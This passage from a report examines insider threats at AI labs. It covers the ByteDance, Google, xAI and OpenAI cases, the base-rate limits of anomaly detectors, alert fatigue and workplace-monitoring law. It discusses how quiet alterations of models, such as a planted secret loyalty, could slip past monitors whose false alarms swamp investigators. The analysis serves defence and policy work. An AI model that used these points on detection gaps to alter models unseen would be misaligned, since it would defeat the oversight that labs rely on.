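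He resigned on December 26. Three days later Google learned that he had presented his own company to a Chinese start-up programme, and it locked his laptop and cut off his network access. It then checked camera footage, which showed that its badge records had his location wrong while he was in China. The FBI searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before his booked flight to Beijing.

Google therefore first suspected Ding at least three weeks before it removed his access, which it did after news of his business activities changed its assessment. A suspected saboteur could do further damage in that time. But removing access after the first conversation would stop an honest employee who had copied some files for a poor reason from working.

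The courts have examined this case more closely than any of the others. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which here meant stealing them to benefit the Chinese government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported in August that Judge Vince Chhabria had thrown out all seven espionage convictions and left the seven for theft in place. On September 1 he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

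Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the judge as writing that the evidence did not let a rational jury conclude that Ding knew or intended, at the time of the uploads, that they would benefit the Chinese government. Prosecutors could show that he took the files and later pursued business in China, but his purpose in 2022 was harder to establish. This matters for proving sabotage from records, because the whole dispute may be about purpose if the accused says the change was a mistake.

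### Alleged theft at xAI

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. It alleges that he copied confidential files from his work laptop on July 25 and resigned three days later. xAI says it discovered the copying on August 11, when it reviewed logs from its security software, and that at a meeting a few days later Li admitted taking files. These are xAI's claims in a civil lawsuit.

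If xAI's account is right, this is the clearest example among the four cases of a log entry leading to an investigation. The entry existed from the first day, but it took 17 days for somebody to look at it and recognise that it mattered. A detector that scored the laptop's activity every night might have raised an alert before Li resigned.

Seventeen days is a long time to discover a theft, because the files could have reached anyone by then. If a lab took that long to discover sabotage of a training run, it could still return to an earlier checkpoint. It would lose less than three weeks of training, plus the time needed to check anything built on the damaged model.

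### Alleged eavesdropping at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan worked as an engineer at OpenAI from July 2025 until the company dismissed him in October 2026. Prosecutors have charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, and he has pleaded not guilty. According to the criminal complaint, as summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a hidden audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on about September 30, and the company determined that somebody had put it there about two days earlier.

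This investigation began with a physical recorder. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company* reports that a security sweep found it, which other accounts don't mention. Software that monitors files and accounts could not have detected the recorder directly. The alleged target, executives' conversations in a meeting, was also unusual for an engineer at a company whose main code repository is open to so many staff, since such conversations may never reach a repository.

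Prosecutors allege that Alfozan used an AI productivity tool to ask about OpenAI's meeting rooms, including where outside partners usually met staff and which meetings a particular room had that day. *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, an account of the filing on the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat, dates these questions to between August 17 and September 16, so the first left a digital trace six weeks before anyone found the recorder. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, which relays a report by Fortune, adds that prosecutors cite queries in an internal tool about meetings with a Saudi ministry and a Saudi state AI company.

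No public account suggests that these questions worried anyone at the time, and it is hard to see why they would have. People in large offices often ask about meeting rooms. Alfozan is Saudi, and a detector that flagged Saudi employees for their interest in Saudi visitors would mostly be flagging people for their national origin. The questions seem suspicious now because investigators read them after finding a recorder in one of the rooms.

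Prosecutors also cite questions about recording equipment sent to an AI chatbot from an account associated with Alfozan's wife. The complaint does not name the chatbot. If it belonged to another company, OpenAI could not have seen these questions by monitoring its own systems.

Cameras in the building recorded Alfozan near the conference room several times in September, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. Kikar HaShabbat reports eight occasions, and The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports nearly a dozen. The room itself had no camera when the recorder was placed there. Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* reports, citing the complaint, that it had one by early October. Prosecutors say this camera filmed him looking behind the television on October 5. That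 same day, OpenAI personnel found a second, similar device in an unattended bag that also held his wallet and identification. The FBI arrested him on October 9.

Much of the strongest evidence described in the complaint comes from the five days after the discovery, when the company knew which room to watch. A lab that suspected sabotage of a particular training run could similarly record every change to that run in much more detail than would be practical across the whole company. It would have to weigh this against the risk of leaving a suspect with access.

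OpenAI says it used its own AI models to understand the device, trace its origin and so identify the employee who had planted it. The company has presented the case as an example of AI helping against sophisticated threats. It has not explained which records the models analysed, whether they also flagged innocent people, or how much the cameras contributed, and it did not answer the Los Angeles Times' request for more information. The claim is plausible because the task resembles tracing a leak to the press, for which OpenAI reportedly already uses a version of ChatGPT. The case is some evidence that AI can speed up an investigation, but it doesn't show whether AI would have noticed anything without the recorder.

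The allegations have shifted since the arrest. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports that prosecutors, in an October filing, left open whether Alfozan wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government or both. In November they told the court they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. About a week later, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*, a prosecutor said investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and had found company trade-secret material on his computer. The judge still ordered his release on a $1 million bond. One of his lawyers expects most, if not all, of the government's concerns to prove unfounded. The trial is due to begin on January 20, but the defence wants to postpone it.

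If any of the alleged meeting recordings date from before September 28, OpenAI's apparently quick discovery would look much slower. In October the company said it had seen no sign that Alfozan had improperly accessed its model weights, source code or customer data. It is not yet clear whether the material on his computer changes that assessment.

### Carnegie Mellon's studies of sabotage

Most of what researchers know about insider sabotage comes from other industries and predates large AI models. In *Insider Threat Study* (2005), Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, from the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon's CERT programme, examined 49 cases of computer sabotage from 1996 to 2002. In most cases, the organisation noticed the sabotage only when a system behaved strangely or stopped working. Most of the saboteurs had received administrator or other privileged access when hired, but fewer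 than half still had authorised access when they attacked.

In *The "Big Picture" of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (2008), Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak of Carnegie Mellon found that most of the saboteurs in the cases they studied were disgruntled and that the majority attacked after losing their jobs. In many cases the organisation had failed to detect technical warning signs, such as the creation of an unapproved account. Managers had also often ignored visible warning signs in the person's conduct at work.

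These findings are encouraging for monitoring because many saboteurs left traces before they did any damage. However, the researchers started from known saboteurs, so they could see how many had shown a particular sign but not how many honest employees at the same organisations had also shown it. A lab needs both numbers to know whether an alert based on that sign would be worth having.

The cases also differ from the sabotage that should worry an AI lab most. Many of these saboteurs would have been stopped if their accounts had been closed when they left, which doesn't require a baseline of normal activity. The damage was also easy to notice, since staff who use a customer database find out the same morning if someone wipes it. ByteDance's case partly fits this older pattern, in which someone with a grievance disrupts other people's work. A secret loyalty in a model would not disrupt anyone's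 work before the model was in use, and might not do so afterwards.

### From the first act to the first suspicion

The public dates allow a rough comparison of the four AI company cases.

| Company | Kind of case | First known act | First known suspicion | Gap | What prompted it | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Sabotage | June 2024 | By August 2024 | At most three months | Not public | The company's own finding, with no known court ruling |
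| Google | Theft | May 21, 2022 | December 2023 | More than 18 months | Probably records of file transfers | Convicted of theft, appeal pending |
| xAI | Alleged theft | July 25, 2025 | August 11, 2025 | 17 days | A review of logs | Allegations in a civil lawsuit |
| OpenAI | Alleged spying | About September 28, 2026 | September 30, 2026 | About two days | A physical device | Charged, has pleaded not guilty |

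None of these accounts describes an anomaly detector raising the first suspicion, but one may have played a part, since companies have good reasons not to reveal how they catch people. Judging by what is public, records were mostly useful after somebody already had a reason to look. At OpenAI they helped connect a recorder to a person. At Google they let prosecutors date uploads from well over a year earlier.

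This use of records depends on keeping them for a long time. If a company in Google's position had deleted its transfer logs after 12 months, by December 2023 it would have lost the logs for more than half of the period in which Ding was uploading files. A lab would probably need to keep its logs even longer to investigate sabotage, because a flaw may be discovered only when customers use the model, or when a later model trained on its output shows the same flaw.

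Investigators also need a reason to start reconstructing what happened. In the theft cases, the reason was copied files or a hidden device. At ByteDance, it may have been failed training jobs. If a saboteur makes a model slightly worse and the lab blames an unlucky choice of settings, nobody has a reason to check the logs, however complete they are.

### The cases nobody knows about

A case of sabotage becomes public only if somebody notices the harm, suspects a person instead of a bug, and tells outsiders. ByteDance made its statement in response to rumours, about two months after it dismissed the intern. Without the rumours, the company might never have disclosed the incident, and this report would have no case of training sabotage to describe.

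The known cases are a skewed sample because labs are more likely to discover sabotage with obvious effects. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that insiders across the industry crash other people's jobs 50 times and quietly alter a model 50 times. If labs discover 80% of the crashes and 4% of the alterations, they will know of 40 crashes and two alterations. Crashes would make up 95% of the known cases but only half of all cases. A lab that designed its detector around the known cases would therefore prepare mainly for the kind of sabotage that labs already catch.

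Detection times in the table are skewed as well, because a recent case can appear there only if somebody discovered it quickly. A theft that began in July 2026 and took 18 months to notice, as Ding's did at Google, would come to light in January 2028. The shorter times at xAI (17 days) and OpenAI (two days) therefore don't show that detection has improved.

The public record also leaves out many of monitoring's successes. If a detector flags an odd change, a manager speaks to the engineer privately and the engineer leaves a month later, the case never becomes public. The record also excludes employees who considered sabotage but decided against it because the company keeps logs. So four cases in about five years could mean that labs catch nearly every insider early or that they miss nearly all of them. The ByteDance case, if the company's finding is correct, shows that training sabotage happens,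 but not how often.

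## False alarms and the cost of investigating them

At a lab with 3,000 staff who each work 250 days a year, a detector that scores each person's activity once per working day produces 750,000 scores a year. Suppose one employee commits sabotage on 20 days that year. A detector with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 16 of those days. It would also raise about 7,500 false alarms, or 30 every working day, so only about one alert in 470 would be correct.

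Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate. The share of all user-days that are both malicious and flagged is b × r, and the share that are innocent but flagged is (1 − b) × f. Precision is therefore:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Here b, the share of days that are malicious, is 20/750,000, or one in 37,500, and precision is about 0.2%. Perfect recall would raise it only to 0.27%, because innocent days outnumber malicious ones so heavily that precision depends mainly on the false-positive rate. For half of all alerts to be right, the rate of true alerts, b × r, must equal the rate of false alerts, (1 − b) × f, which requires a false-positive rate of about 2 in 100,000.

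| False-positive rate | False alerts a year | How often | Precision, if recall stays at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7,500 | 30 a day | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 750 | 3 a day | 2% |
| 0.01% | 75 | One or two a week | 18% |
| 0.002% | 15 | One every three weeks or so | 52% |

The table keeps recall at 80% in every row, which is generous because a higher threshold also misses more misconduct. In one simulation in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework*, with eight insiders among 42 people, raising a simple detector's threshold improved precision only from 35% to 46%, while recall fell from 91% to 75% and detection took three times as long. The assumed rate of one saboteur a year among 3,000 staff is also a guess. If the lab had one every ten years, precision at a 1% false-positive rate would be about 0.02%.

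Most detectors in the benchmark tests had false-positive rates between 3% and 8%, more than a thousand times too high for this lab. Google's Facade can work at far lower rates, but it would probably miss people who sabotage their own projects.

### Axelsson's argument and the replies to it

Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) makes this argument about software that detects intruders on a computer network. He imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users and a million log records a day. He assumed two attacks a day, each touching ten records, which gives a base rate of 2 in 100,000, close to our lab's. Even a detector that caught every attack would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. With 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of alarms would be right, and he thought nobody would still be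 paying attention.

All the anomaly detectors whose results he reviewed had false-positive rates at least ten times too high, though some detectors that looked for known attacks came close to the target. He stressed that his attack numbers were assumptions, and that nobody had proved detectors could never meet the standard. He also assumed that each attack was brief, and accepted that longer misuse of an account might leave many more records to work with. That exception matters here because sabotage may take weeks.

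The arithmetic is not in dispute, so later researchers have mostly changed how they measure detectors. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) describes a measure that includes the base rate. It is the fraction by which the detector's output reduces uncertainty about whether an intrusion is happening. The detector in our example would score about 0.28 out of 1, or about 0.68 if its false-positive rate were 2 in 100,000. The survey also describes evaluating detectors by cost, adding the expense of running a detector to the damage from the attacks it misses. Both approaches require an estimate of how common attacks are, and no lab has a good estimate for sabotage.

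Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that the field has largely forgotten Axelsson's point. He estimates that false-alarm rates had improved at most tenfold in nearly twenty years, while the volume of data had grown by much more. In his example, a network receives 2.5 terabytes a day, its detector wrongly flags 0.37% of packets, and each analyst clears 12 alerts an hour. The network would need about 37,000 analysts on duty at any time. The figure is so high partly because he scores every packet separately, and he concedes that larger units are less of a problem. A lab can avoid the worst of this problem by scoring each user's activity over a whole day.

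Erbacher also objects to reporting a detector's accuracy, the share of all cases it gets right. At our lab, a detector that never raised an alert would be 99.997% accurate. He wants researchers to study false positives as closely as detected attacks, to learn what the false positives have in common and which ones software could safely remove.

Some developers consider a missed attack worse than a false alarm. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its developers expected, which they attributed to the base rate. They still preferred to have analysts sift through the extra alerts than to risk missing an attack. This preference can make financial sense. If each alert cost $500 to investigate (an invented figure), our lab would spend about $3.8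 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of a ruined frontier training run. But the money is well spent only if the investigators recognise the real alerts.

### Investigators' time and attention

One or two people could handle our lab's thirty alerts a day if each took 10 to 20 minutes. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of security teams, assumes ten minutes for a low-severity alert: two to sort it, five to analyse it and three to write it up. Those numbers come from practitioners' experience, because there is no standard way to measure the effort. *SherAgent* (2026) reports that human analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes for each high-severity alert.

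An alert about sabotage would probably take much longer to investigate than a typical security alert. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving et al., 2026) describes 14 months in a university's security centre, where two of the researchers worked as analysts. For a typical alert, an analyst checks whether an outside address has a bad reputation, finds which machine on the network contacted it, and traces that machine to its owner. Analysts spend most of the time copying values between systems, and the final judgement is quick. An AI assistant that did the lookups saved its heaviest users an estimated 30–50% of their time, though this relies on the analysts' own estimates of how long the work used to take.

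When an alert concerns a change to training code, looking up the records would be quick, but judging the change would take much longer. Somebody who understands the code has to read it, work out what it would do to the model, and perhaps rerun an experiment. At two hours per alert, 30 alerts a day would occupy seven or eight good engineers full time, and the lab would rather have them doing research. An assistant that only gathers records would save little of that time.

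False alarms use up analysts' attention as well as their time, and attention is harder to replace. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement at one large security centre in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. That is about a twentieth of the precision in our example. The paper reports that when most alerts are false, analysts cope by suppressing whole categories, skimming for the alerts marked most severe, and trusting the software's severity labels too much. At a lab, suppressing every alert about overwritten checkpoints would save hours each week, but analysts would miss any that came from real sabotage.

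Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue by three things a lab could measure: the share of alerts that nobody judges, the false-positive rate, and the fall in analysts' accuracy during a shift. They warn that little of the research they reviewed was done in working security centres. *CORTEX* (2025) cites the best-known failure, the breach at the US retailer Target, as a case of real warnings lost among false ones.

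Even a tired team has several chances to catch a saboteur who triggers 16 alerts. If investigators recognised each real alert only 10% of the time, independently, they would have an 81% chance of recognising at least one. In practice the chances are not independent, because once someone has closed an alert about an engineer with the note "new project", the next investigator will probably accept the same explanation faster. Showing investigators a person's earlier alerts without the earlier verdicts might help, though they would repeat some work.

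The work also wears people out. *Cyber Exodus* (2026) cites a small survey by Arora and Hastings in which 44% of 50 security practitioners reported severe work-related stress and burnout. They mostly blamed the nature of the work, unsupportive workplaces and unrealistic expectations, so fewer false alarms would relieve only part of the stress.

Security staff don't all see false positives as their main problem. In an earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues, cited in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026), interviewees were more troubled by managers' focus on metrics. Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations. As these practitioners handed more work to language models, their concern moved from false alarms to the risk that people would rely too much on the model and miss real attacks. Most preferred a model that assists an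 analyst to one that closes alerts by itself.

In the university study, the AI assistant marked 40 of 108 alerts as uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of those as benign. The analysts were probably right, since 15 came from one pattern that is common on a student network. But nobody independently checked the verdicts, and the analysts often deleted the assistant's caveats before filing the report. If one of those 26 alerts had been a real attack, the report might not have shown that it was ever marked uncertain.

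### Why AI research sets off so many alarms

Anomaly detectors work best where people do much the same thing every day, as in a payroll office. Research staff at an AI lab start jobs at midnight because processors are free then, leave coding agents running until morning, and move terabytes of checkpoints between data centres. One of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees had a language model that kept flagging the company's backups as theft because they were large, encrypted and ran at night. A lab could easily exempt scheduled backups, but much of its large-scale copying follows no schedule.

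Many experiments also happen only once. In a sample of 596 alerts, *SherAgent* found that more than half were the first of their kind, so analysts had no earlier case to compare them with. The proportion might well be higher at a lab, where researchers are supposed to try new things. A researcher who deliberately corrupts a dataset to study how models fail would leave records much like those of a saboteur poisoning one.

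False alarms often come in bursts when projects change. When a lab starts a large training run, dozens of people may get new access, write to unfamiliar storage and work late in the same week. An average of 30 false alerts a day could mean ten on most days and 200 at the launch. Investigators would then have the least time for each alert when an undetected change to the run could do the most damage. Google's method of removing alerts that several teammates trigger together would help.

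Investigators also lack the knowledge they need to tell whether an alert is real. The university's analysts knew that students often set up private connections to their own machines, but the AI assistant had no way to look this up. At a lab, the only people who know why a dataset has changed may be the researcher who changed it and one or two colleagues. The investigator can ask them, but if the alert is real, the saboteur will learn from the question that someone has noticed.

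### The cost of interrupting research

If false alarms were spread randomly across our lab's staff, about 92% of staff would trigger at least one in a year. If each alert took an hour of a researcher's time to explain, that would add up to 7,500 hours a year, nearly four people's full-time work. This doesn't include the time it takes to get back into a hard problem or the strain on people who have done nothing wrong.

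Stopping work while someone investigates costs much more. Suppose a training run uses 10,000 processors at $2 an hour each, and the lab pauses it for four hours after an alert. The pause wastes $80,000 of computing. If one false alert in 100 led to such a pause, the lab would lose $6 million a year, and its release dates would slip as well. (All these prices and rates are invented.)

A lab would often do better to let the run continue and keep the last trusted checkpoint. It then wastes the four hours only if the alert is real. With a precision of 0.2%, the expected loss from carrying on is about $170, whereas pausing always costs $80,000. This works only if the lab can undo the damage by going back to an earlier checkpoint, so it doesn't work for an alert about someone deleting those checkpoints. A lab therefore needs different responses for reversible and irreversible actions.

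Thurner and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about whether software should lock accounts automatically. One thought a mistaken lock would matter little because an administrator could undo it the next day, while another considered automatic action too risky. A mistaken lock would probably disrupt more work at an AI lab than at most companies, because one researcher's account may be running several experiments and a dozen agents. A temporary block on deleting files or overwriting checkpoints would leave most of that work running.

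### Four ways to reduce false alarms

A lab can limit investigations to a fixed number of the highest-scoring people, such as the ten a day that Google's researchers envisage. This would cut our lab's workload by two-thirds, but even if the limit excluded none of the 16 real alerts, precision would be only 0.6%. Some evidence suggests that real attacks rank highly. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* summarises work by Nikolov, Debatty and Mees, who added simulated attacks to real logs and found nearly all of them in the top 20, although those attacks imitated outside hackers. A fixed limit also makes recall depend on what everyone else is doing, since a score that ranks fifth on a quiet day might rank fiftieth during a launch.

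Because sabotage may take many days, a lab can reduce false alarms by adding up each person's alerts over several weeks. Suppose the lab investigates only people whom the detector flags on at least four days in a period of 20 working days, and the saboteur is active on all 20 days of one period. The detector should flag about 16 of those days, so the saboteur almost certainly reaches the threshold, typically on about the fifth day. If each innocent person has an independent 1% chance of being flagged each day, the chance of four or more flags in 20 days is about 1 in 23,000. With 3,000 staff and 12.5 periods a year, the lab would wrongly investigate fewer than two people a year on average.

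That is a large improvement, but it depends on false alarms falling at random across staff. The evidence-based detector described earlier seems to have falsely flagged the same people repeatedly in its CERT test. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 staff have unusual jobs and trigger a false alarm on 10% of days, while the others never do. The overall false-positive rate is still 1%, but each of the 300 has a 13% chance of reaching four flags in any period.

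| How the lab counts | False alerts a year | Real alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each user-day separately | 7,500 | 16 | 0.2% |
| Four flags in 20 days, false alarms random | 1.6 | 1 | 38% |
| Four flags in 20 days, false alarms on 300 people | 500 | 1 | 0.2% |

In the last row, the lab has only two cases a day to investigate instead of 30, but precision is back to its original level. A better baseline for those 300 people would help more than a longer period. Misses can also cluster in the same people. If 80% recall means that the detector flags four out of five saboteurs every day and never flags the fifth, adding up alerts won't find the fifth. A single harmful edit also can't produce four flags, because it happens on only one day.

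Requiring two sources to agree has the same weakness. Suppose the lab investigates only when a second detector reading different records flags the same user-day. Suppose this detector also has 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. If the two detectors' errors are independent, false alarms fall to 75 a year and true alerts to about 13, for a precision of 15%. If the second detector instead flags a fifth of the first one's false alarms, 1,500 remain and precision is below 1%. Some overlap is likely, because a new project changes the files a person opens, the jobs they run and the hours they keep at once. Requiring agreement also lowers recall, which fell from 100% to 84% with the simulated evidence gate described earlier.

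The fourth option is to watch fewer systems. If the lab monitored only the data, code and checkpoints of its main training run, and 150 people worked on them, it would score 37,500 user-days a year. False alerts would fall to 375, or three every two working days, and precision would rise to about 4%, provided the saboteur was one of the 150. With so few alerts, an engineer would have time to read each flagged change properly. But the lab would be unlikely to notice sabotage elsewhere, such as in the small experiments that determine how the next model is trained. Recall would probably fall as well, because these 150 people have routine reasons to change the most important files.

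## Privacy, law and trust in the workplace

Monitoring only the main training run also limits what the lab learns about its employees' private lives. Complete records of an engineer's working day would contain any harmful edit, but they might also contain a search for cancer clinics, an application to a rival lab, messages about forming a union or an email to a journalist. Security teams never had time to read all of this for every employee, but a language model could read the messages of 3,000 people overnight. The lab could use it to look for staff who are likely to resign as easily as for staff who might damage a checkpoint.

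### What the records reveal

The table lists the main kinds of record, roughly from least to most intrusive. The order and the last column are judgements.

| Record | What else it can reveal | Value against sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Writes to checkpoints and datasets | Little beyond working hours | High |
| Code changes and training jobs | Pace and quality of work | High |
| Logins, badge entries and location | Medical appointments, religious observance, friendships | Moderate, mainly for linking an account to a person |
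| Websites visited | Illness, job hunting, interest in a union | Low |
| Senders, recipients and times of messages | Contact with journalists, regulators or union organisers | Low |
| Text of messages and of requests to AI tools | Almost anything | Moderate, because it can explain a change |
| Keystrokes and screenshots | Passwords, bank details, drafts never sent | Low |
| Psychological profiles and inferred mood | Temperament, mental health | Unproven |

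Sabotage has to change a model, code or data, so the most useful records are mostly near the top of the table. Keystroke logs add little when the repository already records every changed line. Psychological profiles may even do harm, as the profile fields did in Angdembay's test.

The hardest decision is whether to monitor the text of staff messages, because reading them is very intrusive but may provide the only evidence that a suspicious deletion was innocent.

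### Data protection and human rights in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers a lab's staff in EU countries, and British law has very similar rules. An employer needs a legal ground for monitoring, and consent rarely qualifies because employees can't easily refuse. A lab would more likely rely on its "legitimate interests", which include network security. The monitoring must be necessary for that purpose, and the employees' interests must not outweigh the lab's. The lab must collect no more than it needs, tell staff what it collects, and assess the risks in advance if they are likely to be high. Stricter rules apply to data about health and union membership.

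A lab could easily justify logging checkpoint writes on these terms, but it would struggle to justify recording keystrokes, since less intrusive records serve the same purpose better.

In December 2024, France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, fined a property company €40,000 for excessive monitoring of its staff. The company's software logged staff as inactive after 3 to 15 minutes without keyboard or mouse use, and two cameras continuously recorded video and sound in work and break areas (Lewis Silkin, 2025). According to PILA's *French supervisory body fines real estate company for excessive employee monitoring* (2025), the software also took regular screenshots, and the cameras were meant to prevent theft. That security purpose did not excuse constant filming.

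The CNIL had earlier fined Amazon's French warehouse business €32 million over its tracking of workers' scanners. The regulator also thought it excessive to keep all the data on all workers for 31 days (Insurance Journal, 2024). Amazon disagreed and reserved the right to appeal. An AI lab has a better reason to keep records than a warehouse has to keep productivity figures, because the lab may have to trace an old flaw in a model. But that reason applies much more to records of changes in code and weights than to records of everything an employee did.

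The leading human rights case is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017. Mr Bărbulescu's employer dismissed him for using its equipment for personal messages. The company had confronted him with a 45-page transcript of his conversations with his brother and fiancée. Although he had signed a rule against personal use, the Court held by eleven votes to six that Romania had failed to protect his privacy. The Romanian courts had not established whether the company had warned him that it might monitor his messages, and they had ignored the fact that he didn't know it might read their contents.

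The judgment gives national courts six factors to consider:

1. whether the employer gave clear notice in advance;
2. how far the monitoring went, including whether it covered the content of messages or only their flow, how long it lasted and how many people saw the results;
3. whether the employer had legitimate reasons, which must be weightier for reading content;
4. whether a less intrusive method would have worked;
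5. what happened to the employee, and whether the employer used the results for the stated purpose;
6. what safeguards protected the employee.

In *Grand Chamber judgment in the case of Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a question-and-answer note on its ruling, the European Court of Human Rights stresses that the ruling does not ban monitoring. A lab that announced its system, recorded changes to models and code, and opened messages only after an alert would have a good case, but the case would be weaker if a language model read every message. The lab could argue that software reading a single message is less intrusive than a colleague reading it, and that seems right. But software can also read everyone's messages and draw conclusions from all of them together, which no team of people could do.

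The European Court of Human Rights has been more tolerant of secret monitoring when the employer already had a suspect. Its *Surveillance at workplace* (2022) summarises a Spanish case in which a supermarket secretly filmed employees it suspected of theft. The Court accepted the filming because the supermarket reasonably suspected serious misconduct and had suffered losses. In a German case, the Court noted that the filming had lasted two weeks and covered only the area around a cash desk, and that few people had seen the footage.

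A high anomaly score alone can hardly give a lab the reasonable suspicion it needs to secretly read someone's messages if only one alert in 470 is correct, as in the example of the lab with 3,000 staff. An investigator would first need further evidence, such as a harmful change that the person's assigned work doesn't explain.

### Whether the AI Act covers security tools

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including those intended to "monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers. If a tool checks whether a finished checkpoint has changed, a lab could argue convincingly that the tool protects models and does not evaluate staff. That argument is much weaker for a detector that gives each employee a daily score, especially if managers use the scores to decide whom to discipline.

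The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would rule out some ways of avoiding the high-risk label. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, so having a person make the final decision doesn't by itself remove the label. If several AI components together influence a decision about someone, the Commission would treat them as one system. A lab therefore couldn't avoid the rules by separating the anomaly detector from the language model that investigates its alerts. In *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, DLA Piper interprets the draft's main test as whether a system materially influences employment decisions.

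The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people. Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that profiling includes automated evaluation of a person's reliability or behaviour, and that this matters for monitoring tools that use behavioural scores. A detector with a baseline for each employee almost certainly profiles them, so it is unlikely to qualify for the exemption if its purpose falls within the worker-monitoring category.

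The guidelines are still a draft, so this reading could change. According to Digital Policy Alert, the duty to retain the system's logs applies to this class of high-risk systems from December 2, 2027. The rules also require human oversight and adequate accuracy, and an employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system. The accuracy duty could be useful because it would push labs to measure how often their detectors flag innocent people.

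### Employment and surveillance law in the United States

American law gives employers more freedom. The federal Wiretap Act makes it a crime to intercept communications intentionally, but generally allows it with one party's consent, which many employers get through a policy that staff accept when they join. A company that provides the communication service can also intercept messages where necessary to protect its rights or property, and a related law lets it access messages stored on its own systems. Most records of file writes and training jobs are not communications between people, so these laws hardly affect the records most useful against sabotage.

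New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring. In California, recording a confidential conversation generally requires everyone's consent, which complicates recording calls with outsiders. Federal labour law forbids employers from spying on union organising, so a lab that searched its chat logs for talk of a union could break the law even if it collected the logs for security.

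California went further on September 30, 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two relevant laws. The first, SB 947, or the No Robo Bosses Act, applies from July 1, 2027. It forbids an employer to rely solely on an automated decision system when disciplining or dismissing someone, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). If the employer relies "primarily" on the system, a person must corroborate the decision from the underlying data or other evidence, such as work product or interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the system's output, the employer can't use it for that decision.

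The definition covers scores that help people make decisions and materially affect someone. It excludes firewalls, antivirus software and tools for managing identity and access, but doesn't mention anomaly detectors. A detector whose score contributed to a dismissal would probably count. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out that the law doesn't define "primarily", and much may depend on that word. If a detector raised the first alert and an engineer then found a harmful edit, the lab could reasonably say it relied primarily on the edit.

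SB 947 applies when a lab disciplines or dismisses staff, and does not stop it from scoring or investigating them. A careful lab would want human corroboration before discipline or dismissal anyway. An employee dismissed primarily because of a score must receive written notice and can ask for a description of their own data that the system used. The description gives an innocent employee something to challenge, but it could also show a saboteur which records mattered. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, so lawsuits are likely to worry a lab more.

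The second law, AB 1883, takes effect on January 1, 2027, which is also Anthropic's target date for "eyes on everything". GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) gives a definition of workplace surveillance tools that covers most staff monitoring software. The law bans using AI in such tools to infer an employee's emotional state. Song and Zheng's detector uses the mood of text as an input, so using it to monitor staff in California might be unlawful.

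The law does not prohibit surveillance tools used to ensure safety. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* calls the scope of that provision an important open question, and an AI lab might try to apply it to the safety of its models. Both laws also exempt some national security work under federal rules or contracts. According to Mondaq's *Three New California AI Statutes*, Newsom has asked legislators to refine AB 1883's scope, so it may change.

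### Effects on stress, trust and misconduct

Staff may resent monitoring even when it is legal. *The Impact of Electronic Monitoring on Employees' Job Satisfaction, Stress, Performance, and Counterproductive Work Behavior* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined results from 70 samples. It reports correlations (r), which range from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no relationship. Monitoring was associated with slightly more stress (r = 0.11), slightly lower job satisfaction (r = −0.10) and slightly more misconduct (r = 0.09). It had almost no relationship with performance (r = −0.01).

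These effects are small. A correlation of r = 0.09 means, roughly, that about 54.5% of monitored workers would misbehave more than the typical worker, compared with 45.5% of unmonitored workers. The correlation also doesn't prove that monitoring causes misconduct, since employers with more misconduct have more reason to monitor. The misconduct in such studies is mostly minor, such as working slowly on purpose, so it is a poor guide to how often somebody would sabotage a model.

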